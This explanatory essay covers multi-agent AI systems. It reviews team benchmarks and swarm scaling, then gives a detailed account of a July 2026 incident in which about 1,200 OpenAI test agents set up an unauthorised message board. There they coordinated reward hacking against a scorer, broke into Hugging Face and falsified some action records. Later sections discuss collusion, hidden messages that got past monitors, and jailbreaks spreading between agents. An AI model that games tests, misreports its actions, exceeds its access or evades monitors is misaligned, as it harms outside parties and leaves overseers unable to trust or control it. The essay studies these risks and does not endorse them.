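| Office tasks | 62.9% | 62.1% | about 56% |
| Repairing software | 52.2% | 50.6% | 44.4% |
| Work at a command line | 34.4% | 27.8% | 35.0% |
| Crafting in Minecraft | 56.8% | 28.2% | 17.0% |

Teams helped greatly with financial analysis, where one agent could read a company's filings while another followed news about its regulators and a third examined its operations. A single agent had to do these tasks one after another, and it ran out of turns before it had looked widely enough.

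In the Minecraft tasks, every kind of team did much worse than a single agent. A single agent made a diorite wall in three short steps: it looked up the recipe, moved the blocks into place and crafted the wall. A centralised team assigned one agent to research the recipe and another to check the inventory, which every agent could already see. Only the third agent did necessary work, and the team used up its budget on messages.

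Debate worked best for web research and office tasks, but the gains were small, with success rising from 31.8% to 34.7% and from 62.9% to 66.4%. Averaged over all six sets of tasks and all four kinds of team, the teams did 0.3% worse than single agents. The number of agents had no statistically significant effect by itself. (The software and command-line tests used only 20 tasks each, so small differences there mean little.)

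Teams also tended to lose their advantage once a single agent could do about 45% of the tasks on its own, but the pattern is loose. Debating teams still did slightly better than the single agent in the office tasks, where it was well above that level, and a centralised team did worse than the single agent at the command line, where it was well below. The statistical model behind the threshold explains a little over a third of the variation in the results. It is more useful for choosing between forms of organisation, since it picked the best one for 87% of configurations it had not seen, compared with 20% for random guessing.

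Teams may still be useful as models improve, because people give better models harder work. The models that Kim and colleagues tested are more than a year old, and a current model working alone would probably pass the 45% threshold on several of these tests. But on the hardest tasks that anyone attempts, a single agent will often fail more than half the time, and a team may help if the work can be divided.

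### Was the budget really equal?

Even though the agents in a team shared the turns, Kim and colleagues found that teams needed more tokens than a single agent for the same performance, from 1.6 times as many for independent teams to 6.2 times as many for hybrid ones. Some of the improvement in financial analysis may therefore have come from extra computation.

Two Stanford researchers controlled for this more strictly. According to Tandemly's *One agent thinking, not five* (2026), they gave a single model and several kinds of team the same number of thinking tokens, the tokens a model spends on reasoning. The problems needed "multi-hop" reasoning, in which each step depends on the one before, such as finding out who directed a film and then where that director was born. The teams' advantage mostly disappeared, and the single agent did better in most settings.

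The two studies can be reconciled because their tasks differ. The steps in a chain of reasoning must be done in order, and an agent that already has all the facts gains nothing by passing them to another agent. Financial analysis also requires finding the facts. If the filings are long and numerous, several agents can each read some of them closely and report the few figures that matter. Repeating the financial test with the Stanford researchers' stricter budget would show how much of the 28-point gain came from dividing the work.

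### How errors spread in each kind of team

Kim and colleagues also estimated how much extra work coordination failures caused for each kind of team. They compared records of the teams' work with those of the single agent, which they set at 1. The figure was 4.4 for centralised teams, 5.1 for hybrid teams, 7.8 for decentralised teams and 17.2 for independent teams.

The order makes sense. An orchestrator that receives three reports can notice that one gives a company's revenue in thousands and another in millions, and can send the figure back before other agents build on it. Agents in a debate can catch the same mistake, but they may first argue from it for several rounds. In an independent team, no agent sees the others' work, so the mistake goes into the final answer.

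Independent teams succeeded on average 37.0% of the time, compared with 46.6% for single agents. Their failure rate was therefore 63.0% instead of 53.4%, or about 1.2 times as high, so the 17.2 does not mean that they give 17 times as many wrong answers. Once Kim and colleagues took account of other measurements, such as how efficiently a team used its turns, the error figures no longer predicted performance. An orchestrator seems to help mostly by preventing wasted effort.

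The poor results of independent teams are also consistent with the formula for repeated attempts. That formula counts a success if any agent finds the answer, provided somebody can identify it. These teams joined all their answers together without trying to identify the best, which loses most of the benefit of making several attempts. A vote, or a program that tests each answer, might have given quite different results.

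### What ten times as many agents are worth

Four agents are too few to draw many conclusions from about groups of 10,000. The philosopher Toby Ord looked at larger groups in the essay *Swarm Scaling*, which Clark (2026) quotes and discusses in *Import AI 475*. Ord treats a swarm as another way to use more computation on a problem, and compares it with letting one agent think for longer.

Ord and Noam Brown both report that a swarm of four agents takes half as long as a single agent and uses twice as many tokens, though they may be relying on the same data.

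Economists who study research call this kind of loss "stepping on toes", because people in a large field duplicate each other's work and get in each other's way. In their models, n researchers achieve as much as n^λ researchers would without this loss, with λ between 0 and 1. Ord estimates that running ten times as many agents helps as much as giving a single agent 3 to 5 times as many tokens, which puts λ between about 0.5 and 0.7.

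The loss grows quickly with the number of agents. If the same rule held at larger scales, 100 agents would match one agent thinking 9 to 25 times as long, and 10,000 agents would match one thinking 81 to 625 times as long. The 10,000 agents would use 16 to 123 times as many tokens as the single agent to get the same result. A company might pay that for an answer it needs this week, but it would be a poor use of a fixed budget when there is no hurry.

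For the Navier–Stokes run, this range widens the earlier estimate for a single agent from roughly a year to between ten months and six years.

If a single agent gains 10 points on a test each time its tokens increase tenfold, a tenfold increase in agents should add between 5 and 7 points. Thinking for longer is therefore a better use of computation when there is time to wait. But very long thinking also has diminishing returns, and past a certain length an agent may lose track of its own work. Adding agents may then be the only way to use more computation.

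*When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) measured token use in a more ordinary job, developing applications. (Its title refers to Fred Brooks's book on software projects, which warned that adding programmers to a late project makes it later.) Tokens per agent fell as the team grew to about eight agents, then rose because the agents used more tokens on coordination. The total number of tokens rose throughout, so a team of about eight was the most efficient only in tokens per agent. A company might reasonably choose a larger team to finish sooner or a smaller one to save money.

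Nobody has yet found a general law for groups of agents comparable to the ones that predict how a model improves with more data and computing power. Genewein and colleagues suggest that a group's abilities might grow in proportion to its size, or even faster, but Ord's figures show slower growth. Among studies of how groups trade time against total tokens, Genewein and colleagues cite Ord's and *Economy of Minds* (Qi, Su and colleagues, 2026), which is about agents that coordinate through economic exchange. They expect growth to depend on how well a task divides and how the group is organised. If so, λ may have no single value.

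### Training a team as a team

A λ of 0.5 or 0.7 may also reflect poor teamwork. Until recently, developers mostly created teams by writing instructions for models trained to work alone. In August 2025, Epoch AI's *Why future AI agents will be trained to work together* predicted that developers would start training agents to cooperate.

The Chinese company Moonshot did so with its Kimi K2.5 model, described in a February 2026 technical report. Doubleword's *The swarm that designs itself* explains the method, which Moonshot calls Parallel-Agent Reinforcement Learning. An orchestrator receives a task, decides how to divide it, creates sub-agents and runs them in parallel. The sub-agents send back short conclusions without the raw material behind them. Reinforcement learning then adjusts the orchestrator based on the results, but does not change the sub-agents' neural networks.

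Freezing the sub-agents makes it easier to learn from failure. When a team gives a wrong answer, the orchestrator may have assigned the work badly or a sub-agent may have done it badly, and if both are changing at once, training can reward or punish the wrong one. With fixed sub-agents, any improvement has to come from better decisions by the orchestrator about what to delegate and to how many sub-agents. The drawback is that the sub-agents never learn to work better with the orchestrator, for example by reporting relevant doubts. *Dr. MAS*, in contrast, trained the verifier, the search agent and the answering agent.

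Moonshot measures speed in "critical steps", according to the blog gu-log (2026). For each stage of the work, this measure adds the orchestrator's steps to those of the slowest sub-agent working in parallel. Suppose the orchestrator spends 10 steps planning and combining results, and its three sub-agents take 10, 12 and 30 steps. The total is 62 steps, but only 40 are critical, because the two faster sub-agents finish while the slowest is still working. Splitting the 30-step job evenly between two sub-agents would reduce the critical steps to 25, but splitting the first sub-agent's 10-step job would leave them at 40.

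An orchestrator rewarded simply for running agents in parallel can hack that reward by breaking an easy task into trivial pieces and handing them to many sub-agents, which looks like teamwork but saves no time. Counting critical steps removes the reward for doing this. However, the measure ignores cost. An orchestrator that creates 30 more sub-agents to shorten the slowest branch by a single step improves its score, even if it doubles the bill.

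The trained swarm finished the work 4.5 times as fast as a single agent. By Amdahl's formula, a speed-up that large is possible only if at most about 22% of the work is sequential. Doubleword built its own system on this framework, so it has a commercial reason to be enthusiastic.

Moonshot's result shows that an orchestrator can learn to find the parallel parts of a task, which people previously had to point out. The 4.5-fold speed-up does not by itself mean that the swarm can solve problems that a single Kimi agent never could. But orchestrators that divide work well would also avoid mistakes like the one with the diorite wall, so a trained team may lose less than the untrained teams that Kim and colleagues measured.

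### Naam's argument that agents add speed more than intelligence

The futurist Ramez Naam (2026) argues from this kind of evidence, in *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, that extra agents mainly make AI faster. He thinks the gains in intelligence, by which he means the ability to solve harder problems, shrink very quickly as agents are added and may stop altogether.

Naam argues against the idea of an intelligence explosion driven by AI research. In an earlier essay he had argued that AI systems which improve AI face diminishing returns at every step, and that the loop is roughly five to ten times too weak to keep itself going. He doubts that a company could make up for this by running millions of AI researchers at once, because studies that predict an explosion assume far larger gains from parallel agents than experiments have found. He compares the two in one chart for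 up to 100 agents and in another for up to a billion, where they differ by orders of magnitude. He finds it hard to see how even billions of copies of today's models could make one breakthrough after another on the hardest problems.

One of his figures comes from OpenAI, which used 124 times as many tokens per researcher as before but ran only 1.6 times as many experiments per researcher. If the relation were steady, ten times as many tokens would yield only 1.25 times as many experiments, far less than Ord's estimate for agents would suggest. But experiments in AI research also need chips, which extra tokens do not supply. The tokens may instead have gone into choosing better experiments, checking code or analysing results, none of which would be included in the count. The figure is good evidence that research has other bottlenecks, but weaker evidence about what agents can contribute without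 them.

Naam has less experimental data than he would like and expects to revise the estimates. He says that better ways of dividing up problems could change the result. He also suspects that the obstacle may lie in the structure of machine-learning research. If each idea depends on the result of the last experiment, the work forms one of Chai's long chains, and more agents would not shorten it.

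### From a hundred agents to a billion

The jump from Naam's first chart to his second is a factor of ten million, and extrapolating that far greatly magnifies small errors. Suppose ten agents score 10 points more than one agent on some test, and 100 agents score another 8 points more. If each further tenfold increase adds four-fifths as much as the one before, a billion agents will score about 43 points more than one. But a test with a few dozen problems can easily be wrong by several points. If the second gain was really 5 points and the gains keep halving, the total is only about 20. If it was really 10 and the gains never shrink, the total is 90. The same experiment is therefore compatible with a group that has nearly stopped improving and with one that keeps improving steadily.

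The choice of units matters as much as measurement error. With Ord's lower value, λ = 0.5, a billion agents are equivalent to one agent with about 32,000 times as many tokens. If each tenfold increase in tokens adds 10 points to a test score, the same billion agents gain 45 points. Naam's second chart divides each curve's gain by its gain from one agent to ten. On that scale, the same billion agents gain about 15,000 in effective tokens but 9 in test scores. Economic models usually count research effort, while experiments usually report scores, so a fair comparison requires converting one into the other.

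A fixed test also has a maximum score. If a single agent already solves 70% of the problems, a group can add at most 30 percentage points, so the curve has to flatten however capable the group is. To find out whether large groups can solve harder problems, researchers would need problems on which a single agent scores close to zero even with a long time to think. Those are also the most expensive problems to run thousands of agents on.

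Clark reports that Ord reached a less reassuring conclusion than Naam from similar evidence. Ord had hoped to find a lower λ, which would make it harder for AI research to accelerate itself. At 0.5 to 0.7, agents lose a lot of effort to duplication, but about as much as human researchers do, and human research has still produced a great deal. Clark concludes that swarms could make an intelligence explosion more likely. Ord's and Naam's positions are closer than they sound, because even steeply diminishing returns can leave a large total if the number of agents grows fast enough, and they disagree about whether that total would be enough for an intelligence explosion.

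Naam's distinction between speed and intelligence is also less sharp in practice, since an agent that would take 300 years to solve a problem can't help anyone who needs the answer now. Genewein and colleagues include speed in their bar for superintelligence. They find it hard to argue that millions or billions of human-level systems, each running far faster than a person, would fall short of it. Their example adds more than numbers, because faster systems also finish sequential steps sooner. It also assumes systems that are at human level in every area, whereas Naam's claim is about copies of today's models.

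Noah Smith, the economist who published Naam's essay on his blog, found the argument interesting but was unsure how much it mattered while the underlying models kept improving steadily, with or without swarms. If no copy of this year's model can solve a problem, next year's model may still solve it one time in a thousand, and 10,000 agents running that model would almost certainly solve it.

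## The 1,200 agents that organised themselves in July 2026

In July 2026, about 1,200 of OpenAI's agents formed a group that nobody had planned, unlike the Navier–Stokes agents and the teams in the scaling experiments, which people had set up to work together. The agents were working on separate security tests, and OpenAI meant to keep them isolated from one another, but they found a place to leave messages, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in about five days, and organised a joint effort to cheat. About 700 of them took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, in which agents broke into its systems and copied private data. Some agents also falsified parts of the records of their actions.

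Two detailed accounts appeared on August 26. One is OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). The other is *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), which reports what the three investigators found during six days at OpenAI's offices. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work for METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, and Ryan Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. When the investigators write that an agent believed or wanted something, they are relying on the reasoning it wrote out before acting.

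### A test with broken questions

The test, ExploitGym, has 898 tasks. In each one, an agent receives software with a known weakness and has to use it to retrieve a hidden piece of data, the flag. The test's makers estimate that 30–40% of the tasks are unintentionally impossible because the weakness is not serious enough.

From July 7, OpenAI started tens of thousands of agents on these tasks, some with enough compute to run for days. About 95% of the agents that later joined the attack were copies of one internal research model, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

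Agents with impossible tasks began looking for other ways to score. Some noticed traces of other agents in a service from which they all downloaded software. On the evening of July 8, an agent that had concluded its task was impossible posted a request for ideas on this service. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages.

Within an hour of that first request, one agent suggested a way to work out the flag for any task, and another soon confirmed that it worked. Any agent could have submitted its flag and received full marks. But the agents had read the research paper on ExploitGym and believed that the scorer would also check how they had obtained the flag. The group spent the next few days trying to fool this check, which OpenAI's version did not include.

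Most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face were trying to find out how the scorer worked. Journalists at first assumed that the agents were trying to steal the answers, but Platformer later corrected its report because the agents could already work out every answer.

### From requests for help to a hierarchy

About ten hours after the message board opened, a new agent arrived with the same task as the founder and a much larger remaining budget. The founder sent it a file of notes and let it take over the research. The new agent complained of "too many duplicate efforts" and began handing out assignments.

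Wijk and colleagues estimate that this coordinator sent about 10% of all assignments on the board while it was active. Its share was nearer 20% on July 9 and had fallen to about 5% by July 11, when other coordinators were directing much of the attack. It was influential, but it never controlled the group as an orchestrator controls a team. The agents it assigned work to often passed parts of it on to others. In a random sample of 30 agents, nine had received work that could be traced back to the coordinator. With a sample this small, the true share could be anywhere from about a sixth to a half.

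The agents also developed rules. An agent could veto a plan or call a hold, which asked others to pause. Some shared resources had a named owner. In one team, only the owner was allowed to change a certain file. The file disappeared and the owner didn't answer. A teammate looked up how long the group had waited in an earlier case, announced a countdown, and restored the file when nobody objected. The owner later came back and thanked the teammate.

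Other agents followed the rules in a way that defeated the rules' purpose. One posted a riskier plan, allowed about 40 seconds for a veto, and went ahead when none arrived.

As the board grew crowded, two agents separately came up with personal mailboxes. Nobody wrote to the first mailbox, but other agents copied the second. On July 13, after an agent accidentally posted under another's name, some agents started adding cryptographic signatures to important messages so that recipients could check who had sent them. Nineteen agents sent 429 signed messages that day. At least one recipient acted on a signed message without checking the signature.

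### Agents that risked their own task

Some information about the scorer became available only after an agent had submitted its answer, and by then the agent had shut down. A few agents arranged for a report to reach the board after their shutdown. The report could not help the sender, and a mistake in setting it up could make the sender fail its task. An agent working alone could never have learned this information, no matter how long it ran, so this is the clearest case of something only the group could do.

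The coordinator gave some agents the job of recruiting volunteers for such experiments, preferably agents whose budgets had almost run out. When one volunteer wanted to delay its experiment for two hours, a recruiter replied that the volunteer had no score left to lose and that the result "saves hundreds". The volunteer seems to have given in. Another volunteer tried something risky on itself and sent no more messages, and other agents warned everyone not to repeat the test.

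In *Ajeya Cotra*, an interview with one of the investigators, Patel asked whether these were really sacrifices. Agents that had already seen the worked-out flag thought the scorer would fail them whatever they did, and called themselves "poisoned". One of them still had a large budget and hesitated, then reasoned, "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational."

An agent in that position needs very little concern for others to volunteer. Suppose it thinks it has a 2% chance of passing, and an experiment that ends its run would raise the chances of 500 other agents by 0.1 percentage points each. On average, the experiment would lead to 0.5 more passes among the others and 0.02 fewer for the volunteer. Volunteering therefore makes sense for any agent that values another's success at least one twenty-fifth as much as its own.

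The agent that had first proposed the reports from after shutdown had more to lose. It agreed to try a more ambitious version but dropped out minutes before submitting, because it had decided that the flag it already had was probably good enough and that the experiment might ruin its run.

Still, agents shared discoveries that did not help with their own tasks, and Wijk and colleagues saw no agents that used others' work without contributing. They had an AI system classify the reasons of 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour, and an agent could have several. It found that 97 wanted information about the scorer or access to it, while 21 mentioned helping other agents or the group. Self-interest therefore seems to explain more of the attack than loyalty does.

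### How agents took on each other's goals

On the morning of July 11, one agent found a way to obtain data from Hugging Face's servers. Another did the same and posted instructions. The share of agents on the board taking part in the attack then rose from about 20% to over 90% within hours, though some may have joined only briefly.

Many of the agents recognised that this was outside their assignment. One acknowledged this, then wrote, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

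OpenAI describes an agent that paused before running code on Hugging Face's systems, noting that its instructions did not allow it to harm an outside company. Another agent, which had no more authority than the first, then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. The first agent treated this as authorisation and carried on. An agent working alone might also have persuaded itself to continue, but it could not have mistaken another agent's message for permission.

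Agents sometimes restrained one another too. One proposed to email the owner of a private dataset from a compromised account and asked the board for consent or a veto. Another objected that this would be social engineering, which means getting access by manipulating people, and the first agent dropped the idea. This is roughly how Kaplan hoped members of his network would stop each other's harmful plans. But nearly all the agents, probably including the one that objected, were taking part in the attack, which broke a much larger rule than the one against social engineering.

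A few agents refused to join, but none told a human. A search of the transcripts found only three to six agents that considered telling one. Some agents with doubts took them to the board instead, as if it were the proper authority.

The attack slowed early on July 12, when a large number of agents stopped at the same moment, including all eleven that the investigators' AI tools had picked out as its main coordinators. Wijk and colleagues don't know why. Hugging Face shut out the remaining agents the next day. On July 19, agents running on a different model found material that the first group had left behind and used it to regain control of part of OpenAI's systems.

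### The causes OpenAI named

OpenAI attributes the behaviour to reward hacking, persistence on tasks that seemed impossible, unauthorised communication, and the agents' readiness to adopt one another's goals.

The model had practised reward hacking during training. In one exercise, an agent that was supposed to recreate a piece of software broke into the place where the original was stored and copied it. It received a high reward, which made similar behaviour more likely. OpenAI later searched the records of a training run that had contributed to the model and found that agents probed systems they had no legitimate reason to access increasingly often as training went on.

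Because the agents persisted when they failed at a task, they began looking for loopholes. No OpenAI model had ever produced a correct answer to 198 of the 898 tasks. These were 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board, so each was about 47 times as likely to come up as a task that some model had solved. The test's makers estimated that 30–40% of the tasks were impossible, which would mean at least 269. The two figures can both be right, because a model may find the correct flag by a route other than the intended one. Agents that were allowed to do more reasoning were also more likely to join the board. They could earn no credit by reporting that a task was impossible.

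OpenAI trains some of its models to divide work among several agents through an official tool, and its technical report says that the internal model's training was partly meant to improve this skill. The company believes that the agents communicated without authorisation because the habit carried over to tasks in which the tool was switched off. On May 12, for example, an agent that lacked a file it needed left a note in shared storage asking any other agent that had the file to upload it. During one training run, the overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed about level, but serious forms, such as passing data to other agents, rose sharply.

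This is plausible but unproven. OpenAI has not reported comparing the model with one trained the same way but without the teamwork. Agents that found useful information in others' notes may also have earned higher rewards in training, which could have taught them to look for notes even if nobody had trained them to cooperate. Wijk and colleagues did not examine how the behaviour arose in training, so the only evidence on this comes from OpenAI.

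If the company is right, developers face a trade-off. Training agents to work as a team, as Moonshot did with its orchestrator, may reduce the effort that groups waste, but it may also make agents more inclined to form groups that nobody asked for.

It could also help explain the borrowed goals. In an official team, an agent should usually do what the orchestrator tells it. A message on the board that assigned a task looked much like a legitimate instruction, and one researcher suggested to the investigators that agents obeyed for this reason.

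In its technical report, OpenAI calls the incident an "outlier scenario" that required a rare combination of impossible tasks, persistent models and messages from peers, but the history makes it look less rare. Agents had used a similar board during training since May, until OpenAI erased it by accident in early July while repairing the service. Within a day of the tests restarting, two agents had each started a new board, about five hours apart, and the later one became popular. OpenAI researchers also told Wijk and colleagues that these models generally tended to improvise such boards.

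The agents colluded under most of the conditions that Drexler thought would make collusion easier, except that there were 1,200 of them rather than a few. Being copies of one another may have made up for their numbers, since they often understood each other's cryptic messages immediately, without the context an outsider would have needed.

### What the group achieved

Wijk and colleagues think the group reached several milestones that even a very long-lived agent of similar ability would probably not have reached alone. Besides the reports about the scorer, the group built easier versions of many of the impossible tasks, although the researchers never saw an agent get one accepted in place of the original. They acknowledge that knowing how hard these steps were would require further experiments. As with the Navier–Stokes proof, nobody has given one agent the same total computing power to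 see how far it would get.

The agents also got in each other's way. They overwrote shared files. One agent's programs blocked a queue that others needed, and it ignored their requests to pause. Several agents set off false alarms and had to apologise to the board. Their machines occasionally restarted, and one agent predicted the next wave of restarts from the gap between the last two. It persuaded others to rush their plans, but the restarts did not come at the predicted time.

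The agents originally aimed only to score well, and OpenAI reports that the effort did not improve their scores at all. Within about four hours they had a flag that would have passed, and an agent that submitted it immediately would have done as well as any agent in the group.

The board probably made this mistake worse. It gave the winning flag to agents that might never have worked it out, but it also spread the warning that the flag was useless, or even that seeing it was fatal. The belief was reasonable, because the published version of the test described such a check. But hundreds of copies had relied on the same paper, so their agreement added little evidence that OpenAI's version worked the same way. The group put much of its research into getting round the supposed check and comparatively little into finding out whether it existed.

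None of this makes the group harmless. It failed at its own goal and still broke into a real company.

### How reliable the evidence is

The investigators had about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long, and could read only a tiny part themselves. They delegated most of the analysis to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the incident. One researcher jokingly called the process a "slop-vestigation", according to Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation*. The agents produced well over a thousand pages of analysis and made serious errors. One overlooked a large amount of data when drawing a chart, and another invented differences between two datasets.

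The model also tended to accept the point of view of whichever agent it was reading about. Wijk and colleagues warn that this may have made the agents seem better organised, more impressive or less deceptive than they were. The researchers could not rule out that the model had misled them on purpose, though they found no example of it.

Some findings are therefore much more reliable than others. The number of agents on the board comes from a simple text search, and the number of messages comes from sorting the board's contents by format. The figure of 700 attackers is less reliable because it depends on a model's judgement of each transcript. The tables of motives are even less reliable, because the investigators had no time to check them carefully and an agent's written reasoning may not reflect everything that influenced it.

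The sample also leaves out agents that never found the board. OpenAI started at least 20,000 agents, so the 1,200 were at most about 6% of them. The rest may have had solvable tasks or smaller budgets, or been less inclined to look around, and we cannot tell which from the investigation.

OpenAI chose the dates the investigators could cover and removed some details, mostly about how its models and systems work. It allowed them to publish only thirty verbatim excerpts of the agents' reasoning. The investigators say they noted every removal that was important to their conclusions. They took no payment but accepted about $400,000 in computing credits for the analysis.

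### Warning shot or careless engineering?

Cotra expected to find a few agents that had escaped separately. The group's size and its members' willingness to help one another surprised her. She thinks this may be the clearest warning anyone will get, because these agents were trying to deceive an automated scorer but made little effort to hide from people, and a later group might do both.

Cotra, speaking for herself, also said the incident felt more than halfway from the simple cheating seen six months earlier to an AI takeover that begins inside an AI company. This fraction is hard to interpret, because the agents weren't seeking lasting control of anything and the incident didn't test whether they could evade determined people for months, as a takeover would require. Her point about the rate of change is stronger. Earlier cases typically involved one agent that tampered with a test, while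 this one involved hundreds that kept a research project going after its founders had run out of budget.

Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, a former OpenAI safety engineer, thinks talk of rogue machines distracts from OpenAI's neglect of basic engineering. She adds that OpenAI benefits from the idea that its models have intentions, because it makes them look powerful and shifts blame away from the company. Haldar, in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Hack*, likewise calls the incident a systems problem more than an alignment problem.

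OpenAI's own account gives them plenty of support. Staff noticed agents using a message board in late May. On June 27, responders traced suspicious activity to agents sharing a message board, and advised that the test did not need to stop. The company had software that checks agents' reasoning for signs of trouble, but did not run it on these tests. OpenAI has since found that the software's current version would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in. In a later experiment, agents were over 100 times less likely to attack outside systems when run with the instructions and software OpenAI uses for its public products.

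The engineering failures explain how the agents could communicate, but not why they used the opportunity to assign work, recruit volunteers and attack another company. Better isolation would probably have prevented this group from forming, but these agents were good at finding gaps in their isolation, so what they do once they find one also matters.

Much of the public argument has been about language. Patel wrote a widely read essay that described the agents as civilisations that rose and fell. The Korea Times' *Don't be seduced by the language of AI* (2026) objects to his use of words such as "sacrificed" and "death", and points out that neither of the two reports mentions civilisations. Ann Dooms, a professor at VUB in Brussels, called the essay a clever way to get attention. The writer Venkatesh Rao notes that both camps have a lot of freedom in how they interpret the evidence, because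 there is too much of it for people to read.

Morris (2026), in *I study tribal psychology and build AI agents for my business students*, suggests that the agents were a tribe and not a swarm. Members of a swarm react to their neighbours, as birds in a flock do, while a tribe has norms, respected leaders and institutions that preserve what it knows. The agents' coordinators, vetoes and handovers fit the description of a tribe. Morris also thinks that the agents repeated the steps of human cultural evolution, only much faster. That is less convincing, because the agents had learned about mailboxes, digital signatures and project management from human writing and only had to recognise when these would be useful. Hundreds of agents also dropped what they were doing within hours to attack Hugging Face, which looks a lot like the behaviour of a swarm.

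It is also debatable whether the 1,200 formed a group agent. The cheating projects had an aim that OpenAI had not given to any member, and agents running out of budget passed the work on, so stopping any one agent would not have ended the work. But the group had no settled way to make collective decisions, and most members seem to have joined because they thought its projects would help with their own tasks.

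## How well-behaved agents can form a dangerous group

Well-behaved agents can easily form a dangerous group, though the attack on Hugging Face doesn't show this, because the agents involved had picked up bad habits in training. Similarly, two careful drivers will crash if one keeps left and the other keeps right, even though testing either driver alone would reveal nothing wrong.

The most complete catalogue of such failures is *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025), a report from the Cooperative AI Foundation. It covers only dangers that differ substantially from those a single agent would pose, and sorts them by whether the agents share a goal and whether people want them to cooperate.

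### Miscoordination, conflict and collusion

Miscoordination happens when agents have the same goal but choose incompatible ways to reach it. Hammond and colleagues trained one GPT-3.5 model to make way for emergency vehicles by moving right, as American drivers do, and another to move left, following Indian rules. The models failed to clear a path in 2 of 40 simulations without this training and in 31 of 40 with it. Each model had correctly learned the rules it was taught, so training that makes an agent better at its own job can make a team worse.

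In a conflict, agents with different goals reach an outcome that could have been better for some of them without being worse for the others. Suppose five agents fish a lake that holds 100 tonnes of fish, and whatever they leave doubles by the next season, up to 100 tonnes. They can each take 10 tonnes a season forever, but if each takes 20, they empty the lake in one season. On a benchmark of similar problems, even the most advanced of 15 language models kept the shared resource from collapsing only 54% of the time. This can happen even when every agent is well aligned, since an agent that catches as much as it can for its owner may be doing exactly what the owner asked.

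Collusion is cooperation between agents that are supposed to compete. German petrol stations began adopting self-adjusting pricing software in 2017. Where two stations had a local market to themselves, adopting it raised their profit margins by 28%. Hammond and colleagues think the programs had probably learned to collude. A program can learn this without being told to, by discovering through trial and error that its rival matches every price cut and that cutting prices therefore gains it nothing. Copies might collude even more easily, because an agent that knows its rival runs on the same model can expect the rival to make the same choice, and may keep its own price high for that reason.

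Agents can also pass each other hidden messages. In one experiment the report describes, GPT-4 got secret messages past an equally capable monitor 26% of the time without being trained to do so. The older GPT-3.5 succeeded 18% of the time. The rates rose when the two agents shared background knowledge that the monitor lacked. Kaplan's readable record can therefore look complete while hiding part of what the agents tell each other.

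Better models will probably miscoordinate less because they communicate better, except where agents have to react in a split second. But Hammond and colleagues warn that the same progress could make conflict and collusion worse.

### Faults that travel

The report also lists seven conditions that make these failures more likely. Agents may have private information and reasons to hide it. They may be unable to trust each other's promises, or they may commit themselves to threats that they then have to carry out. Attackers can exploit the connections between them. Agents that react to one another can also set off runaway feedback loops. In 2011, two simple pricing programs on Amazon kept adjusting to each other until both prices for a biology textbook reached $24 million. The remaining conditions are network effects, selection pressures and emergent agency, which matter most in large groups.

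A network effect is a change in the whole group that comes from how its members are connected. For example, small errors can add up as agents pass information along. Hammond and colleagues had GPT-3.5 repeatedly rewrite 100 news articles in different styles, then tested how many factual questions a reader could still answer from the text. Correct answers fell from about 96% to under 60% by the eighth rewrite. On average, each rewrite lost about 6% of the remaining correct answers, so someone who checked a single rewrite might have found the loss acceptable.

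Agents can also spread falsehoods that someone has planted deliberately. In another study they describe, researchers gave one agent a doctored image that made it ignore its safety training and pass the image on. They simulated networks of up to a million agents, and the number of rounds needed to infect every agent grew with the logarithm of the network's size. If each infected agent infects one more in every round, infecting a million agents takes 20 rounds. Other researchers altered one agent's neural network so that it treated a false claim as fact. The claim spread through group chats to agents that had not been altered, and it persisted because agents stored it in the material they later consulted.

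### Checkers that share mistakes

Having several agents check every claim is less effective when they tend to make the same mistakes. If three checkers each err 10% of the time and their errors are independent, a majority is wrong with probability 3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³, or 2.8%. If they always err together, the majority is wrong 10% of the time, the same as a single checker.

*Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) gives the general rule. If N agents are each right with probability p, and their errors have an average correlation of ρ, the share of them that is right has a variance of

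p(1 − p)(1 + (N − 1)ρ) / N

When ρ is zero, the variance shrinks towards zero as the group grows, so a large group of mostly accurate agents is almost certain to have a correct majority. With any positive ρ, the variance never falls below p(1 − p)ρ, however many agents vote.

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) measured how strongly errors were correlated among nine models from seven developers. The models had to decide whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. The average correlation, ρ, was 0.39. A panel of N models is worth N/(1 + (N − 1)ρ) independent votes, which comes to about 2.2 for these nine. A million models with the same correlation would be worth only 2.6. All nine models were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 questions, whereas independent errors would have produced less than one such case.

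The panel was right 72.0% of the time and its best member 71.8%. On two other sets of questions, the best member beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 percentage points. Human annotators were more independent, scoring between 4.0 and 5.8 votes on the same measure.

"Wrong" in this study means disagreeing with the majority of 100 people, and Kohli deliberately included many questions that divided people. Some of the shared errors may therefore be defensible readings. But the panel was worth just 2.0 votes on a different kind of task, picking the better of two answers, so ambiguous sentences can't fully explain the shared errors.

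The pattern is similar where the answers are clearer. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that models which got a multiple-choice question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, while the best single model scored 90.5%. At least one model answered correctly on 98.4% of the questions, so on about 14% of them the group had the right answer but the vote did not select it.

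Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, measured how much it helps to pair models from different families. They looked at how often two models accept the same false claim. If each accepts a false claim with probability p, both do so with probability

p² + ρp(1 − p)

Making two checkers more accurate can help more than making their errors less correlated. Suppose each checker accepts 20% of false claims and the correlation between their errors is 0.36. Both then accept about 10% of false claims. Reducing the correlation to 0.26 lowers this to about 8%, but keeping it at 0.36 and improving each checker so that it accepts only 15% of false claims lowers it to about 7%.

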